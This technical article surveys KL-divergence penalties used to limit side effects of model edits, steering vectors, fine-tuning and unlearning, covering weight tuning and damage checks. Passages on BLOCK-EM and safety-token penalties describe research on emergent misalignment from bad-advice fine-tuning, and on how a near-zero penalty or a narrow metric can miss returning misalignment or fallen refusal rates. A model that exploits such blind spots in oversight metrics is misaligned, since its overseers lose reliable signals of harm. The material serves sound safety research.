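KL and forgetting may be less closely related in practice. *Retaining by Doing* measured a correlation of 0.52 between them (an R² of about 0.27) across several models, methods and datasets. In a comparison of two kinds of supervised training, a larger KL didn't always go with more forgetting. The KL estimates came from only 100 examples, so noise may have weakened the correlation.

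A penalty on the answer about the Wexcombe Museum alone, however precisely it is measured, can't detect whether an edit has also changed the model's answer about the library. *KLOD* trained 3,000 edits at once, and the prompt positions of all those edits worked somewhat like a small retain set. A single edit would provide only a handful of positions. Adding the target-excluded term to an ordinary retain penalty seems sensible in that case, but *KLOD* reports no test of the combination.

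### Picking out particular tokens

A position's prediction can change even when that position is left out of the target loss. *Entropy-KL Divergence-based Token Masking* (2026) excludes tokens from fine-tuning when the model is uncertain and already far from the base model. Predictions at those tokens still drifted because training on the other tokens changed the same weights. The method therefore adds an edited-to-reference KL penalty only at the excluded positions.

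A penalty can also cover only part of the vocabulary. *Guardrails in Logit Space* (2026) penalizes changes in the logits of a fixed list of "safety tokens" while an adapter trains on new data. *Few Tokens, Big Leverage* (2026) ranks vocabulary tokens by their influence on safe behaviour and applies a KL penalty to the highest-ranked ones at answer positions, with larger weights for more influential tokens. Both leave the rest of the vocabulary unpenalized so that the model can learn the new task.

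That freedom can defeat the purpose of the penalty. Suppose a model answers a harmful request with either "Sorry", with a logit of 2, or "Sure", with a logit of 0. It refuses 88 percent of the time. If fine-tuning raises the logit of "Sure" to 4, refusals fall to 12 percent, but a penalty on the logit of "Sorry" alone stays at zero because that logit hasn't changed. A KL that rescales the listed tokens to add up to one has the same weakness, since all of them can become rarer together without changing their proportions. *KLOD* excludes this kind of shift from its penalty by design because the shift is the intended edit, but in safety training it may be the damage the penalty is meant to prevent. Grouping all unlisted tokens into a single "other" outcome would allow the KL to detect it.

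### BLOCK-EM: blocking selected features

A penalty inside the network can be more selective than one on the output if researchers know which internal changes cause the harm. In *BLOCK-EM*, Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026) used such a penalty against emergent misalignment. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on 5,900 examples of bad advice from one field and tried to keep the model from misbehaving outside that field.

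They relied on a sparse autoencoder, a network that describes a hidden activation as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. Theirs had about 131,000 features for layer 20 of 32. They chose 20 of these in three stages:

1. They ran the original model and a misaligned one on 44 prompts and kept the 250 features that increased most and the 250 that decreased most.
2. They used each feature as a steering vector to see whether it could make the original model misbehave and the misaligned model behave. About 80 features went on to the next stage.
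3. They tested each remaining feature at a range of strengths and ranked it by its effect at the greatest strength that kept incoherent replies to 10 percent or less.

The penalty applies at the answer tokens of the fine-tuning examples. For a feature that increases with misalignment, it is

$$\max\big(0,\;z_{\text{tuned}}-z_{\text{ref}}\big)^2$$

where z is the strength of the feature. For a feature that decreases with misalignment, the two strengths trade places. Movement in the harmless direction costs nothing, and neither does any change in the other features.

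Ordinary fine-tuning on bad financial advice produced misaligned replies to 40 percent of general prompts. A penalty weight of 1,000 reduced this to 21 percent with hardly any incoherence. A weight of 100,000 reduced it to 2.8 percent, but 12 percent of the replies were incoherent. Freezing the layers above the penalty worked better. Misalignment fell from 38 to 3 percent, and incoherence stayed close to its level without the penalty.

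The same 20 features, all found with financial advice, also worked in other fields. At a weight of 13,000, misalignment fell by 93 percent on average, incoherence rose by 2.72 percentage points, and the intended bad advice became about 4 percent less frequent in relative terms. The test of general misalignment had only 29 prompts, but each average covers six fields and two training runs.

The result depended on choosing the right features. Twenty random features had no effect, and the 20 that had changed most in the first stage gave only a partial reduction. This may help explain why the activation-distance penalty had almost no effect in *In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, which penalized changes in the whole activation vector at every fifth layer and every token. Another possible explanation is that the penalty's weight was too low.

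Ustaomeroglu and Qu also report that, at similar levels of the intended bad advice, blocking features removed more general misalignment than a KL penalty did. But their KL baseline follows the earlier defence study, so it also penalized the intended advice. They didn't compare feature blocking with a KL penalty on separate retain prompts, like that of Soligo and colleagues, or with one that leaves out the target token.

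Blocking features takes more preparation than a KL penalty because it needs a sparse autoencoder, a deliberately misaligned model and hundreds of steering tests, although the researchers have released their feature lists. A penalty at the final layer worked much less well, as it did for OPIUM, but part of the reason here may be that the autoencoder for that layer came from the base version of the model, not the chat version.

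The misalignment came back with longer training. After two passes through the data at a weight of 3,000, about 32 percent of replies were misaligned, although the penalty had stayed close to zero throughout. Freezing the later layers didn't prevent this. Replacing the layer-20 activation with the original model's at every generated token removed the misalignment completely, so the harmful signal was still passing through layer 20, most likely in features other than the 20 chosen features.

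A second search, on the model whose misalignment had returned, found more features that could steer its behaviour. Blocking a larger set of 100 features, including some of these, kept misalignment lower for longer. A near-zero feature penalty is therefore weak evidence about the model's replies, so it's worth tracking output KL on a separate set of ordinary conversations during training.

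## Set the penalty weight

The penalty weight λ sets how much of the intended effect training gives up to reduce damage on the retain set. For small changes, this trade-off has a simple solution. Let u be the change in the trained parameters and g the gradient of the target objective, so that the effect is about gᵀu. The damage is about ½uᵀFu, where F is the Fisher matrix averaged over the retain set. Training then maximizes

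$$g^{\top}u-\frac{\lambda}{2}\,u^{\top}Fu$$

Setting the derivative, g − λFu, to zero gives

$$u=\frac{F^{-1}g}{\lambda},\qquad \text{effect}=\frac{g^{\top}F^{-1}g}{\lambda},\qquad \text{damage}=\frac{g^{\top}F^{-1}g}{2\lambda^{2}}$$

Doubling λ therefore halves the effect and quarters the damage.

Suppose g = (1, 1) and F = diag(4, 1). Moving either parameter helps the target by the same amount, but moving the first does four times as much damage.

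| Training | u | Effect | Damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| λ = 1 | (0.25, 1) | 1.25 | 0.625 |
| λ = 2 | (0.125, 0.5) | 0.625 | 0.156 |
| No penalty, then scaled down | (0.25, 0.25) | 0.5 | 0.156 |

Changing λ from 1 to 2 shortens u but doesn't change its direction, so for a steering vector in this range, retraining at twice the weight gives the same result as halving the strength. Training with the penalty does give a better direction than training without it. As the last row shows, a vector trained without the penalty and scaled down to the same damage has a fifth less effect than one trained with it.

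Even a tiny λ would give the better direction if training ran to convergence. But training starts along g and turns only as the penalty grows, which takes longer when λ is small. With a limited number of steps, a low weight can leave the vector close to the unpenalized direction.

### Where the rule breaks

The quadratic formula for damage is accurate only for small changes, and the linear formula for the effect fails once the target is nearly certain. Suppose an edit raises the log-odds of "York" by s from a starting probability of 12 percent, with cross-entropy as the target loss and ½fs² as the damage. If λf is 0.03, training stops at s = 4, where "York" has a probability of 88 percent. Doubling λ lowers s only to 3.4 and the probability to 80 percent. The damage falls by 29 percent, instead of the 75 percent that the linear formula predicts, because the gradient of the target loss grows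 as the probability drops.

The formula also fails if F puts no penalty on a direction that helps the target. F then has no inverse, and λ doesn't affect movement in that direction. Only saturation, weight decay or the end of training stops the movement. This is ideal if the direction is harmless. If it causes damage that the retain set doesn't measure, as with the Wexcombe Gallery, raising λ shifts more of the edit into that direction.

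### What KLOD's sweeps found

*KLOD* has separate weights for drift at prompt positions and at answer positions. At answer positions, its penalty leaves out the target token. The table shows the effect of the answer weight after 3,000 CounterFact edits to Llama3-8B, with the prompt weight set to 1.2.

| Answer weight | Rephrased prompts | Locality |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 52.70 | 9.15 |
| 0.2 | 48.23 | 35.33 |
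| 0.4 | 47.43 | 40.37 |
| 0.6 | 47.37 | 44.75 |
| 0.8 | 45.07 | 47.42 |

Raising the weight from 0 to 0.2 adds 26 points of locality, and raising it from 0.2 to 0.8 adds another 12. Locality rises by about 11 points for each point of success lost on rephrased prompts between 0.2 and 0.6, but by only about one point between 0.6 and 0.8, although that last step is not much larger than the variation between random seeds. All five settings succeed on more than 99 percent of the original edit prompts, so the drawback of a higher weight shows up only on rephrased prompts.

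Tripling the prompt weight from 0.5 to 1.5 had little effect. Locality rose from 44.25 to 44.97, and the score on rephrased prompts fell from 48.37 to 46.20. Locality was 41.30 without the prompt term, so a weight of 0.5 already gave most of the gain in locality.

These responses are much weaker than the small-change rule predicts, and one reason is *KLOD*'s 85 percent threshold for the target token. In the two-parameter example, suppose the target loss stops at an effect of 0.5. Any λ up to 2.5 then gives the same u, with a damage of 0.1, because the push is strong enough to reach the threshold. The threshold sets the size of the effect and the penalty determines how it is achieved, so locality shouldn't depend on the weight within that range. It does in practice, perhaps because training stops after 25 passes through the edits and the edits interfere with each other.

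The threshold, which is the target probability at which the push stops, affected results more than either weight did. Edits often failed with a threshold below 40 percent, and most succeeded above 50 percent, where the target is more likely than all other tokens combined. Raising the threshold from 85 to almost 100 percent improved the score on rephrased prompts by 15 points but lowered locality by 25 points. That increase is large in log-odds, from 1.7 to 13.8.

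The shape of the target loss matters as well as the threshold where it stops. Replacing *KLOD*'s target loss with cross-entropy that switches off at the same threshold lowered locality from 44.75 to 37.50, with a similar score on rephrased prompts. Almost all CounterFact targets are a single token, for which both losses stop at the same probability. The gap is probably because cross-entropy pushes less and less as it approaches the threshold, while *KLOD*'s loss pushes equally hard all the way.

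The researchers chose their settings on 500 separate edits from ZsRE, where locality stayed between 88.35 and 88.86 in all seven configurations. Doubling the answer weight from 0.4 to 0.8 raised locality by 0.35 points there and by 7 points in the CounterFact sweep. A tuning set with so little variation in damage can't show which weight is best. Raising the threshold from 75 to 95 percent on the same ZsRE edits improved the score on rephrased prompts by almost five points without lowering locality, so the best threshold also depends on the data.

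### Why weights don't transfer between papers

ROME's code uses a KL weight λ of 0.0625, and Soligo and colleagues used 1,000,000 for a steering vector. These weights are a poor guide to which penalty is stronger, because λ only has meaning relative to the rest of the loss.

- **Sums and means.** Summing the KL over a 100-token reply makes it 100 times as large as averaging it. Averaging over the vocabulary as well shrinks it by a factor of 100,000 or more.
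- **Batch mix.** If a batch has one target example and seven retain examples, and the code averages over all eight, the retain examples together count seven times as much as they would in a separate average.
- **Loss scale.** MEND multiplies its edit loss by 0.1, which has the same effect on the balance as a weight of 10 on its locality loss. A reward out of 100 needs a λ ten times as large as the same reward out of 10.
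- **KL direction.** For the nearly deleted token in the earlier example, reference-to-edited KL pulls about 20 times harder than edited-to-reference KL at the same λ.

The best weight can change with the task, even when the code is identical. The unlearning paper *SAUL* (Choi, Yang and Park, 2026) notes that trade-off weights are sensitive to the dataset, the model and the share of data to forget.

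The KL on the retain set, in nats per token position, is easier to compare than λ. For the Wexcombe Library, "York" starts with a probability of 12 percent. A reference-to-edited KL of 0.001 corresponds to a rise to 13.5 percent, 0.01 to 17 percent and 0.1 to 31 percent.

### Fix a damage budget and let the weight adapt

Since the damage is what matters, an engineer can fix a budget ε for it and let the code find λ. Training then minimizes the target loss under the constraint that the retain KL is at most ε. After each optimizer step, the code updates the weight:

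$$\lambda\leftarrow\max\big(0,\;\lambda+\eta\,(\mathrm{KL}-\varepsilon)\big)$$

The weight λ rises while the damage is over budget and falls while it is under. This is a primal-dual method, in which the model's parameters are the primal variables, λ is the dual variable and η is the dual step size. In the two-parameter example, a budget of 0.156 corresponds to λ = 2. If we start from λ = 1 with η = 2 and solve for u again after each change in λ, the first update already raises λ to 1.94.

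The budget ε has to be above zero. KL is never negative, so with ε = 0 the weight could only rise, and it would keep rising until it suppressed the intended effect.

*Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?* (Li and Kasneci, 2026) uses primal-dual updates to repair steering vectors that make a model easier to jailbreak. Its method, CAST, learns one direction, removes the vector's component along it and restores the vector's original length. The main loss measures how much the vector lowers the probability of refusal words such as "cannot" on harmful prompts. The method also has two constraints, each with its own weight. One limits the KL between the model's outputs with the repaired vector and with the original on prompts that bring out the intended behavior. The other requires that refusal words become no more likely on harmless prompts.

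Weights that adjust during a run can respond to changes that a fixed weight can't. In a run on a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, the false-refusal constraint was violated at first, and its rising weight corrected this over about 150 steps. The model easily met the effect constraint at first, so that constraint's weight fell, then rose again as the repair began to weaken the steering.

The next table shows what happened when Li and Kasneci dropped the constraints for a corrigibility vector on Llama-3.1-8B. All figures are changes from the unsteered model, and the steering effect is on a 10-point scale.

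| Vector | Jailbreak success | Steering effect | False refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | +18.4 points | +1.68 | −1.8 points |
| CAST | +1.6 | +1.75 | −1.8 |
| No false-refusal constraint | +0.2 | +1.50 | +13.2 |
| No effect constraint | −0.7 | −1.34 | +9.8 |
| Neither constraint | −0.7 | −4.15 | +50.4 |

Without constraints, the optimizer protects the model by making it refuse half of the harmless test prompts. When both constraints are applied, the repair barely worsens either measure.

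CAST's safety loss covers only refusal words and can go below zero, unlike a usual retain penalty, so training can push the model past its original behavior. On the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, average jailbreak success was 24.5 percent without steering, 35.0 percent with the original vectors and 15.7 percent after CAST. The drop below the unsteered rate is welcome, but restoring the original behavior would require a full KL on those prompts. A loss that can go below zero also lets Li and Kasneci set the false-refusal tolerance to zero, which would not work with a KL.

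Primal-dual updates reduce tuning but don't eliminate it. Li and Kasneci chose the effect tolerance (0.003 or 0.005 nats per token) by experiment. For each model, they also tuned the starting weights and the dual step size, which ranged from 0.025 to 0.25. Because the problem isn't convex, the final vector isn't guaranteed to meet the constraints exactly, though it came close in their runs.

### Constraints in unlearning

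An augmented Lagrangian adds a squared penalty to the adaptive one. Cheng et al. use it in the first stage of their unlearning method, which raises the loss on the forget set while holding the retain loss at its original value. With Δ for the change in retain loss, they minimize

$$-L_{\text{forget}}+\lambda\Delta+\frac{\mu}{2}\Delta^2,\qquad \lambda\leftarrow\lambda+\mu\Delta$$

The gradient of the retain loss then has an effective weight of λ + μΔ. The μΔ term increases as soon as the constraint is violated, before λ grows. Both terms start at zero, so the retain gradient is zero at the start, as it is with a KL penalty. Because the constraint is an equality, the effective weight turns negative if the retained examples improve for long enough, and training then makes them worse again. A one-sided constraint avoids this.

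Cheng et al. found that raising μ from 5 to 20 hardly changed the results when they made an image classifier forget one class of fish. Test accuracy stayed at 2 to 3 percent on that class and about 78 percent on related classes. They measured both after a second stage that repairs the related classes, which may hide differences produced by the first stage. They tested image classifiers and a small text classifier, not models that generate text.

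An adaptive weight can't resolve a conflict between the constraint and the goal. When Cheng et al. included the related classes in the first-stage constraint, the model still recognized 7 percent of the training images it was meant to forget, compared with none when they left those classes out. Test accuracy on the related classes was also lower, at 73 percent.

Choi and colleagues' method, SAUL, instead puts the constraint on the forget set, minimizing the retain loss while requiring the forget loss to reach a chosen level. Once the forget loss stays above that level, its weight falls to zero and forgetting stops, much as *KLOD*'s target loss switches off. They added SAUL to three existing methods and tested them on TOFU, with a Llama model of about one billion parameters that had to forget 1 percent of the invented authors. At similarly thorough forgetting, the average score on other knowledge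 rose from 61.9 to 64.8 for one method, from 62.6 to 67.1 for another and from 55.2 to 57.6 for the third.

Choi and colleagues also tested an earlier method that constrains the retain side. It scored 66.2 but still answered 8 percent of the forget questions, while SAUL scored 72.8 and answered almost none. SAUL has other components, so the comparison doesn't show which side is better to constrain. The forget threshold has a direct meaning, unlike λ, but you still have to choose it, and Choi and colleagues expect the best value to depend on the data and the model.

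### Scale a finished vector to a budget

For an existing steering vector, the strength is the only thing left to adjust. Azizi, Baghaei Potraghloo and Pedram (2025), in *Activation Steering for Chain-of-Thought Compression*, derive a strength from a KL budget. Their vector makes reasoning models write shorter solutions. If a is the length of the change in the logits per unit of strength γ, then for small changes

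$$\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q)\le\tfrac14\gamma^2a^2,\qquad\text{so}\qquad \gamma_{\max}=\frac{2\sqrt{\varepsilon}}{a}$$

For larger changes, a correction based on the curvature of the later layers reduces γ. The curvature also gives a finite limit when a is zero, so a direction with no second-order penalty can still have a penalty at some lengths.

With a budget of 0.001 nats, Azizi and colleagues cut a 7-billion-parameter model's average solution on a mathematics benchmark from 3,984 tokens to 1,543, while accuracy went from 88.8 to 89.0 percent. When they swept the strength on the same model, accuracy began to fall close to the value the formula gave.

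The formula does not fully guarantee its bound. Azizi and colleagues take the median of *a* over 50 calibration states, so the formula underestimates the sensitivity of about half of them. The derivation covers a change to one token's activation, but in use the vector also alters earlier generated tokens, which later ones attend to. In other cases the bound is far too high. Raising all 128,000 logits by 0.01 changes no probabilities, yet the bound is 3.2 nats.

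It is simpler to measure the KL directly and scale the vector to fit the budget. The KL grows roughly with the square of the strength, so one measurement on the retain set is enough to estimate the right strength. If a strength of 1 gives 0.04 nats and the budget is 0.01, the next strength to try and measure is 0.5. Scaling can't improve the vector's direction, however, so a vector trained with a penalty should have more effect within the same budget.

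### A tuning procedure

1. Average the target loss and the retain KL separately, each over its own token positions, and log both without λ.
2. Train once with λ = 0 and record the intended effect and the KL on held-out retain prompts. If the damage is already acceptable, no penalty is needed.
3. Choose a starting λ from the gradients. At the first step the KL gradient is zero, so measure both gradients partway through the unpenalized run and pick the λ that makes them about equal in size.
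4. Try weights a factor of ten apart, then a factor of two or three apart around the point where the effect starts to drop sharply. Train each run until both losses level off, since narrow solutions can need longer vectors and more steps.
5. Plot effect against held-out damage. Include paraphrases in the measure of effect, and add the unpenalized intervention at several reduced strengths. If the penalized runs lie on the same curve, the penalty is only weakening the intervention.
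6. If the method has to work on many models or targets, take the KL of the best run as the budget and let λ adapt. Use a running average of the KL, because single batches are noisy, and check that λ settles.
7. Repeat the chosen setting with a few random seeds, and report the final KL along with λ.

| Measurement | Too little weight | Too much weight |
|---|---|---|
| Retain KL | Still rising when training ends | Near zero throughout |
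| Intended effect | About the same as with no penalty | Weak, first on paraphrases and then on the training prompts |
| Doubling λ | Large fall in damage, little loss of effect | Large loss of effect, little fall in damage |
| Raising a steering vector's strength | The side effect appears | The intended effect returns without the side effect |

If every penalty weight gives either too much damage or too little effect, the problem is not the weight. The retain set may contain answers that ought to change, or the intervention may be unable to affect the target prompts without also affecting the retained ones.

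## Check for damage the penalty missed

The retain KL in the training log is a poor measure of damage because training is designed to keep it small. It covers only the retain prompts and the token positions in the loss, and it averages over both. In the Wexcombe example, it stayed at zero while the model's answer about the gallery changed to York.

The checks below are ordered roughly from least to most effort, so an intervention that fails an early check can go back to training before anyone runs the later ones.

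1. Measure KL on the retain prompts set aside before training. If it is much higher than the training KL, the penalty has protected particular prompts and not the behavior they stand for.
2. Measure KL on neighbour prompts, including kinds that the retain set lacks. ROME's edits did most of their damage to other facts about the same subject, and RMU's to harmless questions that followed a hazardous one.
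3. Run benchmarks of knowledge, mathematics and instruction following, and compare the two models answer by answer.
4. Let both models write full replies to the same prompts, and read some of them.
5. Compare the result with an unpenalized run that reaches the target equally well.

Very small KL values can be numerical errors. *The KL Divergence Is Never Negative, Except in PyTorch* (2026) compared a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model with copies whose weights were stored at lower precision. For the two closest copies, PyTorch's built-in function understated the average KL by 19 and 4.4 percent and gave negative values at 30 and 12 percent of tokens. Computing the KL from the logits was far more accurate. Comparing the reference model with itself at two batch sizes shows how much of a measured KL is noise.

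### When two answers hide the damage

CounterFact's original test checks only whether the old answer is still more likely than the new one on neighbour prompts. Hoelscher-Obermaier, Persson and colleagues (2023) showed in *Detecting Edit Failures In Large Language Models* that after a ROME edit changed the model's location for the Louvre to Rome, mentioning the Louvre also raised the logits of related words such as "Vatican", which the two-answer test ignores. They therefore added neighbourhood KL, the reference-to-edited KL over the whole vocabulary on neighbour prompts. They also made the prompts harder by putting the edited statement before each one.

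The table gives their results for GPT-J. FT-L is fine-tuning of one layer with a cap on each weight's change.

| Model | Old answer ahead, plain prompt | Old answer ahead, after the edited statement | KL, plain (×10⁻⁵) | KL, after the statement (×10⁻⁵) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 83% | 63% | – | – |
| FT-L | 79% | 54% | 0.32 | 0.52 |
| ROME | 79% | 33% | 0.35 | 1.8 |
| MEMIT | 82% | 40% | 0.09 | 0.99 |

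By either measure, MEMIT looks best on plain prompts, and FT-L looks best when the edited statement comes before the prompt. The unedited model also does worse on these longer prompts, so editing didn't cause all of the fall in the second column. KL avoids this problem because it compares the edited and unedited models on the same prompt.

The KL values probably look negligible because the code divided them by the vocabulary size, as PyTorch does by default. If so, ROME's actual KL after the edited statement is about 0.9 nats.

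### Testing the metrics themselves

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?*, tested whether locality metrics change when the protection of other facts weakens. They used MEMIT to make 2,000 edits to Llama 3 8B in one batch. MEMIT's loss contains λ‖Δk‖², where Δ is the weight change and k is the key of a fact to preserve. They varied λ, which is usually 15,000, from 150 to 1.5 million, and used the average size of Δk to measure how much the edit disturbed other facts.

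They compared the usual accuracy scores with two measures that need no correct answers. One is the KL at the last token of the question. The other is top-k overlap, the share of the model's k most likely next tokens that are the same before and after the edit. With k = 1, this overlap is the share of questions on which the most likely token stays the same.

| λ | CounterFact, old answer ahead | CounterFact, KL | CounterFact, same top token | ZsRE, correct answer tokens | ZsRE, KL | ZsRE, same top token |
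|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 89.3% | 0 | 100% | 38.5% | 0 | 100% |
| 1,500,000 | 89.7% | 0.015 | 95.4% | 39.4% | 0.046 | 82.6% |
| 150,000 | 89.2% | 0.127 | 86.5% | 42.2% | 0.448 | 56.0% |
| 15,000 | 87.7% | 0.431 | 76.8% | 43.4% | 0.659 | 43.6% |
| 1,500 | 87.2% | 0.539 | 74.3% | 43.1% | 0.761 | 38.4% |
| 150 | 87.1% | 0.552 | 74.1% | 42.9% | 1.032 | 29.4% |

Liu and colleagues summarize each column with Kendall's τ, which is 1 if the metric ranks all the settings in the same order as Δk and 0 if the two rankings are unrelated. KL and top-k overlap score 1.00 on both datasets. The two-answer comparison scores 0.87 on CounterFact, and the share of correct answer tokens scores 0.60 on ZsRE.

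These figures ignore the sign of the correlation, which is wrong on ZsRE. Accuracy on unrelated questions rises as the edit disturbs them more, so someone using it to choose λ would tend to pick a weaker penalty. On CounterFact, the two-answer comparison changes in the right direction, but by less than three points. The comparison works better on Qwen2.5-7B, where it falls from 85.8 to 68.5 percent and also has a τ of 1.00.

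The choice of metric changes which editor looks best. Among ten methods tested on ZsRE, AdaEdit had the highest accuracy on unrelated questions, at 48.0 percent, but only 13.8 percent of its top tokens matched the original model's. AlphaEdit had higher accuracy than MEMIT, 45.3 to 43.3 percent, but also a higher KL divergence from the original model, 0.92 to 0.59. The ten methods' rankings on the two datasets agreed much more by KL than by accuracy, with an average rank correlation (τ) of 0.75 against 0.10.

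The test is partly circular, though, because Δk, KL and top-k overlap all measure distance from the original model. Their agreement doesn't show that any of them measures harm. On ZsRE, for example, two thousand edits with short answers could have trained the model to reply with a bare name where it used to start a sentence. That would raise its accuracy and change its first token on most questions without removing any knowledge. Liu and colleagues measured KL at only one position per question, so they can't distinguish a change of format from a change of fact.

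### Averages and rare failures

Suppose 99 prompts have a KL of 0.01 nats each and one has a KL of 5. If the reference model was certain of its answer on that one prompt, the changed model gives that answer a probability of 0.7 percent. The average KL is still about 0.06, which could be mistaken for slight drift on every prompt.

High percentiles show such failures better than the mean does if the test set is large enough. With these 100 prompts, NumPy's 99th percentile is also 0.06, because its default method interpolates between the two highest values. On small sets, it's better to report the maximum. With a thousand prompts in the same proportions, the 99.5th percentile is 5. The test set also has to contain a failure. If one prompt in a hundred fails, a test set needs about 300 random prompts for a 95 percent chance of including at least one failure.

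A KL limit on every prompt is stricter than a limit on the average. In *Sparse Internal Control of Language Models*, Zhang (2026) steered models by changing up to eight internal activations and measured KL on 32 unrelated exam questions. With one method of steering refusals, four of eight runs kept the average KL below 0.001 nats, but only two kept it below 0.001 on every question.

The average over tokens can hide failures in the same way. Suppose every token in one 100-token reply has a KL of 0.01, while in another, one token has a KL of 1 and the rest have 0. Both replies have the same average. Felicio (2026) found in *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* that the share of tokens whose top prediction changes grows roughly with the square root of KL. By that rule, the first reply has ten times as many changed predictions as the second, though the single large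 change may matter more.

Felicio studied 802 compressed or otherwise altered copies of 19 models. At the same average KL, the number of changed predictions varied by up to a factor of four, depending on the model and the text. Total variation, half the sum of the absolute differences between the original and altered models' output distributions, tracked changed predictions much more consistently. When it averaged 0.05, about 5 percent of top predictions had changed.

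KL is still adequate for comparing two interventions on the same model and test set, since it misordered only 0.2 percent of such pairs. Across different models and texts, it misordered 10.8 percent, while total variation misordered 1.3 percent. Felicio warns that these relations need checking for fine-tuned models, and the same applies to trained steering vectors and edits.

### Low KL and lost ability

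A model can lose abilities even when its KL on ordinary text is low. In *WRDO*, Evseev, Solodkin and colleagues (2026) report that an intervention search with a KL target kept one model's perplexity near normal but lowered its score by 40 points on MMLU and 65 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

Two changes with the same KL can also have opposite effects on accuracy. Felicio compared two ways of removing weights from a 4-billion-parameter Gemma model, each with a KL of 0.10 nats on GSM8K. One lowered accuracy by 33.3 points, and the other raised it by 4.8.

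Nikolić, Hadi Zadeh and colleagues (2026) explain in *Displacement Is Not Direction* that a benchmark score changes by the number of answers that go from wrong to right, minus the number that go from right to wrong, while KL mostly tracks the total number of changes. Across 28 low-precision copies of a Qwen model, those with a higher KL tended to score lower, with a rank correlation of −0.72. Among the 17 copies closest to the original, the correlation was zero, although KL still predicted how many answers had changed.

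Using the 99th percentile of KL instead of the mean barely helped, with a correlation of −0.11 among the same 17 copies. High percentiles are therefore useful for finding prompts to read, but not for ranking interventions that have done little damage.

Accuracy can hide damage too. If 60 of 1,000 answers go from right to wrong and 60 others go from wrong to right, the score stays the same although 12 percent of the answers have switched between right and wrong. *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (2024) calls these changes flips and recommends reporting them next to accuracy. Counting them takes no extra model runs, because the original and modified models have already answered the questions.

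*Statistically-Lossless Quantization of Large Language Models* (2026) also provides evidence for a safe range of KL. It added noise to six models and found that accuracy stayed at its original level while KL was below 0.01, then fell roughly linearly as KL increased. This may not hold for trained interventions, because training with a KL penalty favors changes that the penalty doesn't measure, and noise has no such bias.

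### Small changes in long replies

Next-token KLs add up over a reply, so an average of 0.01 nats per token becomes 5 nats over 500 tokens. The changed model is then about 150 times less likely than the original to write the original's own reply, averaging on the log scale. *Causally Evaluating the Learnability of Formal Language Tasks* (2026) uses the sum of next-token KLs to trace a model's errors to particular steps.

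Even a KL of 0.001 can matter over a 200-token reply. In the Wexcombe Library example, it corresponds to a rise in "York" from 12 to 13.5 percent, so the two models choose different cities 1.5 percent of the time even when their random draws are matched as closely as possible. If every token in the reply were this uncertain, the two models would write the same reply only 5 percent of the time. Most tokens in real text are far more predictable, so real replies match for longer before they differ.

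KL measured on fixed text no longer describes the changed model's behavior once its replies differ from the original model's. For example, one wrong number early in a calculation can make every later step wrong.

Free-running replies therefore need their own test. In *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o-mini score replies from 0 to 2 for the intended concept, relevance to the instruction and fluency. They tested 23 methods on two Gemma models and plotted side effects against the strength of the intended effect. Any steering method that expressed the concept more strongly than a well-written prompt also caused more side effects overall.

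The side effects grew when the researchers switched from English prompts to four other languages. One method, SSV, trains a vector by gradient descent on example replies. On the 2-billion-parameter model, it increased concept expression almost as much in the other languages (0.68) as in English (0.71), but relevance loss rose from 0.54 to 0.77 and fluency loss from 0.35 to 0.52. Testing only in the training language would have missed about a third of the damage.

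The prompts must also allow the side effect to appear. If a vector makes a model flatter its users, answers about arithmetic won't show it. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) therefore uses a separate set of prompts for each group of behaviors. It samples four replies at each of five steering strengths and fits a line to the scores. A side effect that grows steadily with strength is less likely to be noise than a difference at a single setting.

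### KL from harmless rewording

KL can also overstate damage. Suppose the original model calls a building "big" 60 percent of the time and "large" 40 percent, and the changed model reverses the two. The KL is 0.08 nats, though the meaning is nearly the same. Raising the chance that the model names the wrong city for a library from 12 to 29 percent would also give a KL of 0.08 nats, but it would make the model less accurate.

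Much of the KL in real text may be of the first kind. *One Model, Two Precisions* (2026) cites a study of compressed models in which high-KL tokens tended to be those where the original model was already uncertain. Such tokens often have several acceptable continuations, though a model can also be uncertain because it learned a fact only weakly.

KL can't distinguish these cases, so a person or a judge model has to read the prompts with the highest KL. Where the possible answers are known, adding up the probabilities of equivalent wordings before computing the KL removes the part that comes from harmless rewording. For the library, "Leeds" and "the city of Leeds" would count as one answer. Harmless rewording is also a reason not to push the retain KL as low as possible, since preserving a choice between synonyms may weaken the intended effect.

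### Comparing at equal success

An intervention can pass every check above because it does very little. The useful comparison is with an unpenalized run that is equally successful on the target, including on rephrased prompts. For example, *KLOD*'s gain in locality shrank from about 43 points to 17 when success on rephrased prompts was equal.

Dividing the damage by the effect favors weak interventions, because for small changes KL grows with the square of the strength while the effect grows in proportion to it. *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* (2026) computes such a ratio, the average KL per unit of change in the logits. The two-parameter example used for setting the penalty weight shows this bias.

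| Training | Effect | Damage | Damage ÷ effect | Damage ÷ effect² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| λ = 1 | 1.25 | 0.625 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| λ = 2 | 0.625 | 0.156 | 0.25 | 0.40 |
| No penalty, then scaled down | 0.5 | 0.156 | 0.31 | 0.63 |

By the simple ratio, the unpenalized run scores better than the run with λ = 1. Dividing by the square of the effect instead puts the unpenalized run last. It also gives both penalized runs the same score, which is right because they differ only in strength. Neither ratio is reliable for larger changes, so it's safer to adjust the strength or the number of training steps until the runs being compared succeed equally often.

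Whether two updates are equally successful also depends on how well the test measures the target. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (Wei, Niu and colleagues, 2025) found that unlearning tests tend to overstate forgetting because they check each fact with a direct question. A model may no longer identify Mount Fuji as a volcano but still retain the facts that it has a crater and that volcanic activity forms craters. Wei and colleagues collect such related facts from the unlearned model and use a stronger model to judge whether the forgotten fact follows from them. Without such a test, an update that removes only the direct answer can appear to forget as much as a more thorough one, with less damage.
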